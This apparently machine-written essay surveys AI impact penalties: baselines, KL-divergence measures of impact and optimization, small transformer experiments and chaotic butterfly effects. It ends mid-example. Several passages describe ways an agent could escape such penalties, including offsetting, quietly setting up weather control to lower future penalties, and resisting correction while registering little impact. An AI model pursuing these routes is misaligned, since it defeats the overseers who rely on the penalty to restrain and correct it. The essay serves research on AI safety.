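# Whether penalizing counterfactual impact can restrain a strong optimizer

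## What an impact penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score in proportion to its counterfactual impact, which is how much the world with the system's action differs from the world without it. AI safety researchers proposed it as protection against badly chosen goals, because hardly anyone can write down a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it. They hoped that if the penalty were added to whatever goal the designer picked, even a bad goal would do little damage.

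An optimizer is a system that tends to bring about outcomes ranked high by some goal, across varied circumstances. An impact penalty assumes that an optimizer that strongly steers the world toward its goal will also register a large impact. This assumption can fail in two ways. First, a system may reach its goal through a change so small that the measure hardly moves. For example, one well-timed message to an undecided official can decide which of two laws a country gets. The penalty then does not restrain the optimizer. Second, a harmless system may register an enormous impact because small disturbances grow. A fan running in an office will have altered the weather some weeks later. The penalty then falls on everything alike, and a designer who wants the system to do any work has to weaken the penalty.

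### Subtracting impact from the goal

The standard statement comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the system's objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u scores the task, R measures the impact, and the weight μ sets how much task score offsets one unit of impact.

Arbital's *Low impact* uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice as its example (Arbital is a wiki whose pages on AI alignment are largely the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky). The apprentice wants a full cauldron and gets a legion of self-replicating broomsticks that fill it over and over, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Some invented numbers show how the penalty deals with this. Let u be 1 if the cauldron ends up full and 0 if it does not, and suppose one broom succeeds with probability 0.99 and an army of brooms with probability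 0.9999. A system that maximizes expected u alone builds the army, for a gain of about 0.01. If the single broom has an impact of 1, the army has an impact of 1,000, and the penalty's weight μ is 0.001, then the single broom scores 0.989 and the army scores just below zero. The system now uses the single broom, and nobody had to think of brooms in advance. This result depends on the weight. If μ were a thousand times larger, the best plan would be to do nothing, and if it were a thousand times smaller, the system would build the army again.

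Armstrong and Levinstein also require that u have an upper bound, and that scores near the bound be fairly easy to reach, while R can grow without limit. If u counted paperclips without limit, a plan that turned the planet into paperclips could make enough of them to outweigh any impact penalty. If u runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores 0 with no impact, then no plan with R above 1/μ can beat doing nothing, because its penalty exceeds the highest possible score. In an earlier version, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (Armstrong, 2012) let the score rise with each paperclip up to a thousand and stay flat after that. The 1/μ limit applies to impact as R measures it, so its effectiveness depends on whether R is large when it ought to be.

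### Why "change little" looked easier than "do no harm"

The obvious alternative to an impact penalty is to list the harms a system must avoid, but that list has to grow with the system's power. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, a weak system told to filter spam will sort the messages, while a very powerful one could satisfy the same goal by shutting down the internet. Similarly, a system told to cure one person's cancer could do so by killing her and every cell in her body. If the designer adds "don't kill anyone", the list then needs something about imprisoning people, and then something about happiness and liberty. Arbital describes a list of things not to disturb as a blacklist, which doesn't protect anything left off it once the system becomes able to affect that thing. Choosing which variables to list also depends on human values in all their detail. "Have fewer side effects",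 by contrast, might have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training.

Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also suggested that many of the dangers of superintelligence would ease if designers could codify what it means to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They added that naive attempts to do this usually reward unintended behavior. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes low impact as an easier target than the full range of human values.

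There is also an argument for indiscriminate caution. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expect side effects to be negative on average, because they push the environment away from a status quo that may already reflect what people want. People have arranged their offices and cities to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make them worse than better. The same caution could also be useful across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

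An impact penalty is hard to define because some changes are the point of the task. If a system is told to paint all cars pink, people will notice that their cars are pink. This is a further consequence of the finished job, and it should not be penalized. If the paint consists of self-replicating machines that go on to consume the neighborhood, that is also a further consequence, but it should be penalized heavily. Arbital concedes that if the only way to separate the two is to call one acceptable and the other bad, low impact is not the simple concept it was supposed to be. Victoria Krakovna, who built several of the main impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably not possible. That seems right, but it may still be possible to define a workable notion of low impact using some information about what people care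 about, and much less than a full account of good and bad.

That weaker form would still matter for systems whose plans nobody can check one by one. A supervisor can review each action a modest system proposes and refuse the bad ones. According to Arbital, an advanced system will probably have more courses of action than its programmers can imagine and check. Naiff and Goel illustrate the difficulty with a problem of Yudkowsky's: get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else. No one today knows how to make such strawberries, so no one could approve the plan step by step, and the system would have to avoid other effects without supervision. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the system estimates R from its own predictions. But a capable search for good plans will also find any plan that does great damage and happens to escape the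 definition of impact.

### The world to compare with

An impact penalty needs a baseline, a comparison world against which to measure the difference an agent makes. Amodei and colleagues gave an example that later work often reuses. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still short out the sockets or damage the walls.

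The simplest baseline is the starting state, the room as it was when the robot began. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase because a broken vase differs from a whole one. But it is also penalized for every other change in the room, including changes other people make, so it can raise its score by preventing those changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer while an agent walks to a goal square. The agent can lift the dish off the belt on its way without taking an extra step. It left the dish alone when there was no penalty, but removed it under a starting-state penalty, because once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state.

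Inaction from the start avoids this. It compares the room now with how it would be if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats in both worlds, so his meal adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a comparison world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the system on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine the start signal running down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the two versions can differ, because a machine that stands idle may still affect its surroundings.

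This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end and break, and reward the agent for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which brings the world back in line with the baseline. They call this offsetting. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths at what it would have been without the cure.

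At every step, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the chosen action with doing nothing at that step. A robot that walks into the vase is penalized once, because the vase would have stayed whole if the robot had stood still. After that, the vase is broken in the baseline too, so the penalty isn't repeated. The baseline also removes the incentive to offset. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back on the belt would be penalized. But some effects are delayed. A vase that the agent has just set on a moving belt is still intact at that moment. To catch the breakage, the calculation has to simulate what would happen after each option if the agent then stayed idle, and compare the results. This is called an inaction rollout.

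The stepwise inaction baseline also has faults. Naiff and Goel note that when a car is entering a bend, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent's action is compared with a world that contains the crash. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. Stepwise inaction with rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but gives it no credit for closing the door, even though we would want it to offset its effect in this way. All three baselines give the same result in the original room, with one robot and one motionless vase. They differ only when something besides the agent is moving, which is always the case outside toy problems.

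Lindner and colleagues separate three choices in the design of any impact penalty: the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. The deviation measure determines how far the actual world is from the baseline, the world it is compared with. Amodei and colleagues warned that this choice matters a great deal, because a spinning fan can count as either a constant feature of a room or a perpetual change, depending on how the designer represents the room. One early measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Later measures are based on how many states the agent can still reach, or how well it could pursue a range of goals (its attainable utility). The weight, written μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula and β or λ elsewhere, scales the penalty. Ideally, it makes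 the penalty for breaking a vase larger than the benefit of the second or two a robot saves by walking through it, and the penalty for breaking eggs smaller than the value of the omelette that requires them.

### From superintelligence to gridworlds

Armstrong's 2012 post started from the observation that when a superintelligent AI is loose in the world, its motivation is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. If the AI's impact were small, its motivation would hardly matter, and a world without it would look much the same. Armstrong asked readers for a mathematical way to measure this. One replied that giving an AI a huge penalty over the whole world to minimize would lead it to exert a great deal of power, for instance by deploying nanotechnology everywhere to cancel its own side effects.

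The follow-up paper, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013), considers a deliberately unrealistic case. An AI is in a box with enough equipment to make paperclips or take over the universe, and a bomb will destroy the contents in an hour. The AI scores 1 if it makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for any difference its existence makes to the probabilities of events after the explosion. If all the assumptions hold, it makes a paperclip and does little else. If it is cleverer than expected, it does nothing, which Armstrong counted as a safety feature. The bomb also destroys the paperclip, so, as Armstrong acknowledged, the design gets no useful work out of the AI.

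Armstrong's paper with Levinstein collected these ideas and several more. It is dated 2015, and Armstrong announced it online in May 2017 in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. Arbital records that critics rejected most of his early suggestions, but calls this progress compared with staring at the problem.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) brought the idea into ordinary machine learning. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post, renamed the penalty an "impact regularizer", and argued that side effects are a concern even without superintelligence, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned side effects into a test that a program could pass or fail. The agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal on a small grid. A score hidden from the agent drops by 5 if the box ends up stuck against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner.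 Two standard learning agents mastered the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score, as the designers expected, because neither agent was built to avoid side effects.

Researchers soon designed measures meant to do better. Krakovna and colleagues published relative reachability in 2018, and Alexander Turner and co-authors generalized it to attainable utility. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and others rewarded an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. In the 2018 paper's grids, the reachability and attainable-utility measures both avoided interference and offsetting when combined with stepwise inaction. Krakovna's group called this a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent. Their modesty was justified, because they tested a tabular Q-learning agent, which learns by filling in a table with a value for each action in each state. Turner's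 group later tested attainable utility in more complex environments, but those tests are still far from involving the kind of superintelligence in Armstrong's 2012 post.

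## Optimization and impact as two separate measurements

An agent can escape an impact penalty only if it can steer the world strongly while changing it little. Testing whether this is possible requires measuring the steering and the change separately on a common scale, which information theory provides.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. To calculate it, multiply each outcome's probability by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

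H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, while logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One bit equals 0.69 nats.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes. Let B be the baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome without the agent, and let P be the probabilities with it. Then

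KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)).

The ratio P(x)/B(x) is the factor by which the agent has multiplied the baseline probability of outcome x. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, weighted by the new probabilities P(x). Suppose an agent bends a fair coin so that it lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is now 1.8 times as likely as before and tails 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero if the agent leaves every probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. It also depends on direction, since straightening the bent coin gives 0.51 nats. If the agent makes possible an outcome that had zero probability under the baseline, the divergence is infinite, so a usable baseline has to give every outcome a nonzero probability.

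Entropy describes one distribution at a time, so it can stay the same after a change that produces a large KL divergence. If an agent swaps a coin biased toward heads for one equally biased toward tails, the entropy stays at 0.33 nats, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.76 nats.

### Ways to measure optimization

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the best-known measure of optimization. It ranks all possible outcomes by some goal, then takes the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without any optimization. The smaller that probability, the stronger the optimization. An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities represents about 20 bits of optimization, because halving the possibilities about 20 times leaves a millionth of them.

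Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes that the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, it has exerted 11 bits of optimization. This figure depends on beliefs about the world without the robot, the same kind of comparison world that an impact penalty uses. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by calculating the bits from a default distribution, which represents what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If an action's results are uncertain, its score is the average over its possible outcomes.

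If the goal only separates success from failure, the agent's expected optimization is p ln(1/q) nats, where q is the probability of success by default and p is the probability of success with the agent. Each success counts as ln(1/q) nats, and a failure counts as zero because every possible outcome is at least as good as a failure.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measures that count how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better, and finds none of them satisfactory. One depends too heavily on the utility of the worst conceivable outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utility into bits so directly that doubling the utility scale doubles the measured optimization, even though utility has no natural unit.

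A reader of that post raised a different objection. Suppose one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. This would be a serious fault in a measure of effort or skill, but it matters less for an impact penalty, because the danger of a badly chosen goal lies in how narrow a range of futures the system brings about, however easily it does so.

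The ranking can also be chosen after the fact. If someone flips a coin thirty times and then declares the resulting string to be the goal, the coin has hit a one-in-a-billion target. Yudkowsky answers that a goal is worth attributing to something only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal itself. Even with a fixed goal, the possibilities may be hard to specify. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts a search algorithm, which tries many candidates, with a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. One can compare the algorithm's final choice with a random candidate, but the missile's other possible paths are counterfactual, so someone has to decide what an unguided flight would look like.

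In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization that needs neither a ranking nor a baseline. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve from a wide range of starting points toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the square root of two. Builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint behave similarly. If someone removes a wall at night, they replace it the next day. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it doesn't return a water molecule to the bottle after someone has moved it outside.

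Flint's definition treats the builders, the bricks and the site as one system, and measures how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. Critics replied that mathematicians already call this an attractor, and that the definition includes dull cases, such as a metal bar whose temperature evens out. But the definition also describes what the system would do if someone tried to stop it, which matters for AI safety and which a single measured outcome cannot show.

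In draft notes from 2023, Alex Altair kept Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits but applied it to changes over time. If eight equally likely states are ranked by preference, the fifth from the bottom is worth 1 bit and the top one 3 bits, so a system that moves from the fifth to the top gains 2 bits. Some systems move toward preferred states wherever they start, so Altair defined counterfactual optimization as this gain minus the average gain over all starting states. If every state leads to the top, the average gain is 1.91 bits, and the system that started in the fifth state scores only 0.09. This correction makes sense for a ball rolling into a valley, but a system that reaches its target from anywhere can also score almost nothing, even though it is an ideal optimizer by Flint's definition.

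Another measure comes from work in spring 2024 by Bostock, an independent researcher. It defines optimization as the entropy of the outcome in a comparison world minus its entropy when the agent acts, so it is positive if the agent narrows the range of outcomes and negative if the agent widens it. You can calculate it without knowing the agent's goal, which is useful when a system's goals are in doubt, but an agent can also score well by narrowing the future to something useless. For example, an agent that is supposed to go out dressed for the weather might stay at home every day. Its outcome would be perfectly predictable, so entropy would be as low as possible even though the agent failed every time.

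A 2026 theorem, proved with considerable help from GPT models, avoids this by measuring how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal distribution. It shows that an agent must have information about its environment to come closer than the best blind policy does, though it needs none just to scramble things.

### The least impact that success requires

Bostock measures impact as the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes with the agent and in the comparison world. This is a distribution difference, because it compares probabilities of outcomes rather than one actual world with one alternative. Its main attraction is that two success rates are enough to calculate its minimum.

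Call the set of successful outcomes S. The baseline gives S a probability of q, and the agent raises this to p. The probability of any particular success is now p times its share among the successes, where before it was q times its former share. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into two parts, ln(p/q) and the logarithm of the change in share. The same happens with failures, where 1−p replaces 1−q. Averaging over all outcomes gives

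KL(P‖B) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p·D₁ + (1−p)·D₀.

Here D₁ is the KL divergence between the new and old shares among the successes, and D₀ is the same quantity for the failures. A KL divergence is never negative, so the last two terms can only add to the total. The impact must therefore be at least

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

An agent reaches this minimum only if D₁ and D₀ are both zero. It has to multiply the probability of every success by the same factor, p/q, and the probability of every failure by (1−p)/(1−q). If one way of succeeding was three times as likely as another, it remains so. Bostock proved the same result by moving a small amount of probability from one successful outcome to another and showing that the divergence rises. Because the divergence is a convex function with a single lowest point, no other arrangement gives a lower divergence.

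For example, suppose that rolling a five or a six on a die counts as success, so q is 1/3, and an agent raises the success rate to 2/3. The impact is smallest, at 0.23 nats, if the agent doubles the chances of both the five and the six and halves the chances of the other four numbers. If it instead rolls a six two-thirds of the time and never a five, with the other four chances still halved, the impact is 0.69 nats, even though the agent is no better at the task.

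The difference between these two figures, 0.46 nats, is the excess impact, meaning measured impact beyond the minimum needed for the success rate achieved. It equals the two extra terms in the formula, so it measures how much the agent has changed the relative probabilities of outcomes that count equally for the task. An agent with excess impact may be clumsy, may be pursuing some further goal, or may have a good reason, omitted from the task description, to prefer sixes. The number alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows where to investigate.

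The result depends on which outcomes the calculation includes. If it records only whether the agent succeeded, the excess is always zero, because the calculation includes no other details that could change. Bostock acknowledged that only details in the model of the future can affect the impact.

### Three cases

In the first case, an agent raises the probability of an unlikely target from q = 0.01 to p = 0.99. The minimum impact is 0.99 ln 99 + 0.01 ln(1/99), or about 4.50 nats, and the expected optimization, p ln(1/q), is 4.56 nats. Designers of impact penalties have this kind of case in mind, where strong optimization and large impact occur together.

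Now suppose the target was already likely, and the agent raises its probability from 0.95 to 0.99. The agent's final success rate is the same, but the minimum impact is only 0.025 nats, about 180 times smaller. Even making success certain would require an impact of only ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. If people want the target, this is harmless, and the agent deserves little credit for it. But if the target is a disaster that was already likely, the agent can cut the chance of avoiding it from one in twenty to one in a hundred with almost no measured impact.

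The third agent scrambles a world with 16 possible outcomes, one with a probability of 0.9 and the others sharing the remaining 0.1 equally. It makes all 16 equally likely, which raises the entropy from 0.60 to 2.77 nats. Its optimization, by the entropy measure, is therefore about −2.18 nats, but its impact is 1.93 nats. If an impact penalty is supposed to detect strong optimizers, this looks like a false alarm.

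This is less of a false alarm if the original outcome was valuable, because the scrambler has cut its probability from 0.9 to 0.0625. An agent whose only goal was to prevent that outcome would have seen its success rate rise from 0.1 to 0.9375. The minimum impact for such a change is exactly the 1.93 nats that the scrambler registered. Flattening the distribution therefore achieves this success rate with the least impact, and Yudkowsky's measure would count it as strong optimization toward the agent's goal. Whether the scrambler is an optimizer depends on whether we measure optimization as any narrowing of the future or as success at a given goal.

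### When the two numbers move together

For a goal of the success-or-failure kind, the bound links impact to optimization directly. Expanding the logarithms turns the minimum impact into

p ln(1/q) + (1−p) ln(1/(1−q)) − h(p),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term is the expected optimization. The second is never negative, and h(p) is never more than ln 2. So the impact is always at least the expected optimization minus 0.69 nats. An agent that exerts 10 nats of optimization, enough to secure something that had a chance of about one in 22,000, must have an impact of at least 9.3 nats. However clever it is, it cannot find a plan that avoids this, because the inequality holds for every distribution of outcomes.

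This supports impact penalties only if impact and optimization are measured against the same baseline and the impact measure covers the outcomes that the goal concerns. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A copy of *Hamlet* on a library shelf therefore represents enormous optimization relative to random letters, but a librarian who leaves it there has no impact relative to a world where the librarian does nothing.

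The inequality also does not account for robustness. For example, a device might keep the water in a tank at a certain level. On an ordinary day, the level would be right 95 percent of the time without the device and is right 99 percent of the time with it, so the minimum impact is 0.025 nats. If someone opens the drain, the level has a 1 percent chance of staying right without the device and still a 99 percent chance with it, so the impact on that day alone is at least 4.50 nats. The device and its strength as an optimizer in Flint's sense are the same on both days. A calculation based on ordinary days gives a small impact because people rarely open the drain. Impact can similarly understate the strength of two agents that back each other up, since removing either one changes little.

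For AI systems, the important case is someone trying to correct the system. Its resistance to correction is tested only when someone is unhappy with what it does. If correction attempts are unlikely under the baseline, a system that would defeat every one of them can register very little impact. Measuring impact conditional on such attempts fixes this, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

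Impact can also be high without any steering, as with the scrambler. The inequality sets a minimum for impact but no maximum. A low reading is therefore more informative than a high one. It rules out strong steering away from the baseline, within the outcomes it covers, whereas a high reading may come from a narrow target, a spread of accidents, or both.

### An experiment with small transformers

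Bostock tested the optimization and impact measures in March and April 2024 on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The test models were tiny, with four sizes between 18,000 and 402,000 parameters. Each learned to predict the next number in an artificial sequence from the previous 20. A fixed rule with a little randomness generated the sequence, so a perfect predictor would be right about 98 percent of the time.

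In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote every second number, and the rule produced the number after it. Training treated an example as a success if the rule's number fell within a chosen set. To succeed, the model had to choose numbers that led the rule to produce one in the set, which is a very simple form of steering the environment. Bostock repeated the training with a narrower and a wider set, and also trained the models on the original prediction task to keep them from forgetting it.

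The comparison future came from what Bostock calls the split-history method, which in effect stops the model's outputs from responding to the actual sequence. Optimization is the difference in entropy between the two futures, and impact is their KL divergence. If the possible outcomes are equally likely in the comparison future, both measures have the same minimum, which one can calculate from the success rate alone.

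Larger models succeeded more often and exerted more optimization. For models tested on the task they had trained on, the measured optimization was mostly close to the predicted value, but some measurements fell below it, which the theory doesn't allow. Bostock attributed this partly to measurement error and partly to the assumption that the comparison outcomes were all equally likely.

When the models were tested on each other's tasks, a model trained for one set of winning numbers often did well on another set, sometimes better than a model of similar size that had trained on it. The success rate was therefore a poor guide to what a model had learned to pursue. But models tested on the wrong task exerted more optimization than their success rates implied, and they could be identified by this excess. For example, suppose six of eight equally likely numbers are winners, and a model produces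 the same winner 85 percent of the time and the same loser the rest of the time. Its success rate implies only 0.03 nats of optimization, since picking a number at random would win 75 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 1.66 nats.

The impact measure separated the models less cleanly. The minimum was lower than expected because the models' success rates were fairly high even in the comparison future. Bostock attributes this to fixed habits from training, which remain when the link to the actual sequence is cut. The split-history method measures only how a model responds to its situation, so a model that did the same harmful thing whatever it saw would register no impact. This is a serious flaw in the baseline for an impact penalty. Bostock suggested that other ways of generating the comparison future would give a family of measures.

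Bostock also estimated the models' optimization and impact from their own predictions instead of the rule. The estimates of optimization were too low for some models, and the estimates of impact were worse. Bostock suspected that the models that steered hardest had also seen the most lopsided examples during training, which distorted their predictions. If so, the systems most in need of a penalty would be the most likely to underestimate it. That would be a problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, in which the system calculates the penalty from its own predictions.

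The experiment is small, by a researcher who admitted to very limited experience with machine learning. The formula for the minimum applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and Bostock noted that extending it to a policy that maximizes some function of the world would require new mathematics or a way to break the policy's goal into such tasks. No model was penalized for its impact, so the results don't show whether a penalty would have restrained any of them. They do show that one can measure excess optimization in a trained network, and that in a simple setting this measurement captures something the success rate misses.

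Later work has examined a KL penalty as a restraint on reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that must stay close to a base policy trained to imitate a trusted demonstrator. In a new situation, the imitator has too little information to rule out everything the demonstrator would never do, so it gives such actions some probability. According to the paper, the imitator should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, and policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple. This means that q in the bound is not small enough. If the base policy gives a drastic plan a chance of one in a thousand, the agent can make it certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, however many steps the plan takes and however much reward it brings. The inequality between impact and optimization still holds, but it protects people only to the extent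 that the baseline gives a low probability to the outcomes they fear.

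## Butterfly effects and the harmless system

A harmless system can have an enormous measured impact if the measure is trajectory difference, the distance between the one world that happens and the one that would have happened otherwise. This measure works in a gridworld that contains only a robot and a vase, because whatever the robot leaves alone stays as it was. Outside the gridworld, small differences spread. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger now may change the weather, which may delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born.

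Arbital has a formula for a measure of this kind. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, π any other policy, and o the outcome. The impact of π is then

E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖],

the expected distance between the two outcomes. If the outcome is the position of every atom, the distance could be how far the atoms have moved in total.

### Every action moves everything

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, turned some of Arbital's remarks about weather into two test cases. In both, a system must cool a data center on Earth, where almost anything it does will eventually rearrange the atmosphere.

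In the ice-age case, the system can do nothing, run ordinary cooling, or bring on an ice age, which cools the building more efficiently. Suppose the task score is 0.90 for ordinary cooling, 0.99 for the ice age and 0 for inaction. Both kinds of cooling displace the air molecules by the same amount, so suppose each has an impact of 1,000, and inaction has an impact of 0. With a weight μ of 0.001, the penalty for either kind of cooling is 1, which puts both below zero, and the system does nothing. With a weight of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.1, and the system chooses the ice age, which scores 0.89 to ordinary cooling's 0.80. The ice age scores 0.09 more than ordinary cooling at every weight, so no weight makes the system choose ordinary cooling, as its designers want.

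These numbers depend on inaction having no impact. If the baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the system on, even an idle system has an impact, because its transistors move electrons and its fans move air. All three options then carry the same penalty, so the system brings on the ice age whatever the penalty's weight. A penalty that has reached its maximum for every action therefore either stops the agent from acting or doesn't restrain it at all, depending on whether the measure counts inaction as having no impact.

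A system that expects to work on several tasks could also incur the maximum penalty once to reduce its future penalties. In Arbital's example, an AI quietly sets up weather control during its first task so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

The ice-age case is easy to fix by measuring average temperatures over large regions instead of the positions of molecules. Ordinary cooling hardly changes the averages, while an ice age lowers them by several degrees. But averages do not help in Filan's hurricane case. The system can run ordinary cooling, which causes some hurricanes and prevents others, or send hurricanes into the industrial countries, whose greenhouse gases make the data center harder to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same, so the difference that matters is where they occur, and ordinary cooling changes that too.

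On AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna what separates a hurricane caused by a butterfly from one caused deliberately, except that people care about one and not the other. Probability gives a partial answer. If ten hurricanes form in a season and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of striking an industrial country, all ten will do so by accident in one season out of ten billion. If a system makes this happen, the KL divergence between the outcomes with it and without it is at least 23 nats. Ordinary cooling moves hurricanes around without making any particular pattern more likely, so its divergence is zero. This distinction does not depend on what people care about, so it cannot distinguish good steering from bad. A system that kept all ten hurricanes away from industrial countries would have a divergence of 1.05 nats, which is small only because about a third of seasons would go that way anyway.

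### Why the flap leaves the odds alone

The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains how an event can depend on a butterfly while its probability does not. A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later there is a tornado in Texas. Park holds every other detail of the atmosphere fixed and considers all the slightly different ways in which the butterfly could have flapped, and all the ways in which it could have stayed still. The laws of physics take each of these to a tornado or to no tornado. The ones that end in a tornado are tiny patches, scattered through both sets like sprinkles through the dough of two cookies. Because the two cookies have the same proportion of sprinkles,

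P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k),

where k stands for the rest of the atmosphere.

Still, if the butterfly hadn't flapped, the tornado would very probably not have happened, because a tornado in one small area at one particular time is improbable whatever came before. Removing the flap amounts to rolling the dice again, and so does changing almost anything else in the distant past.

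The mathematical property behind this is mixing. A system is mixing if, for any two events A and B,

lim P(Bₜ | A₀) = P(B) as t → ∞.

Here A₀ means that A happens at the start, and Bₜ means that B happens at time t. An event is an approximate description that many exact states satisfy. The states that satisfy A start close together and then spread out, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Once the ink is evenly mixed, knowing where the drop fell doesn't help predict anything.

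A sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas also leaves the tornado's probability unchanged, but because no choice about whether or how to sneeze could stop it. When the tornado strikes, the trajectory difference is large for the flap and close to zero for the sneeze, while the distribution difference is close to zero for both.

Park's argument treats the weather as a deterministic chaotic system, which simplifies the physics of the atmosphere, and the probabilities of a tornado with and without the flap become exactly equal only in the limit of infinite time. The result also requires that nobody has picked the flap to suit the outcome. Someone who could tell which flaps lead to a tornado, and always chose one of them, would make the tornado certain. According to Park, steering the weather with butterflies would take "god-like" powers of control and prediction. But a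 strong optimizer is dangerous because it is good at control and prediction, so an impact penalty can rely on this result least for the systems that designers worry about most.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, compared chosen and random disturbances inside a weather model. They started with the atmosphere of September 22, 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north toward Nova Scotia, and searched for small changes that would produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions in the direction that most improves the result. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated storm turned sharply west and reached the mid-Atlantic coast within 48 hours. Its central pressure was 919 hectopascals, which made it stronger than Sandy, at 940. None of 1,000 random disturbances of matching size produced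 a storm near that position or strength.

The search already included a penalty on the size of the changes. With this penalty ten times as heavy, the storm still deepened to 950 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast. A penalty on the size of an intervention can therefore leave much of its effect in place. The model used for the search is too coarse to show a hurricane's core, and nobody could make such changes to a real atmosphere. Two days is also too short for mixing, so the random disturbances mostly moved the storm forward or back along its usual track. Even so, the experiment shows that a chosen disturbance can do much more than a random one of the same size.

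Mixing also raises the question of when to measure impact. If a system deliberately sends a hurricane into a city, the probabilities for the weather ten years later will be the same as if it hadn't, because mixing erases the effects of deliberate disturbances as well as accidental ones. A measure that covered only the later weather would therefore miss the hurricane, even though the people it killed would still be dead. The measure has to include variables that don't mix, such as who is alive, or cover the weather at the time of the hurricane.

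### A chaotic system small enough to calculate

The doubling map takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1.

The map doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.6875, it gives 0.375, then 0.75, then 0.5. Each step moves the binary digits of x one place to the left and drops the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 (0.6875) becomes 0.011 (0.375). The first digit is 1 if x is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. In this example, a first digit of 1 means that a storm hits the coast.

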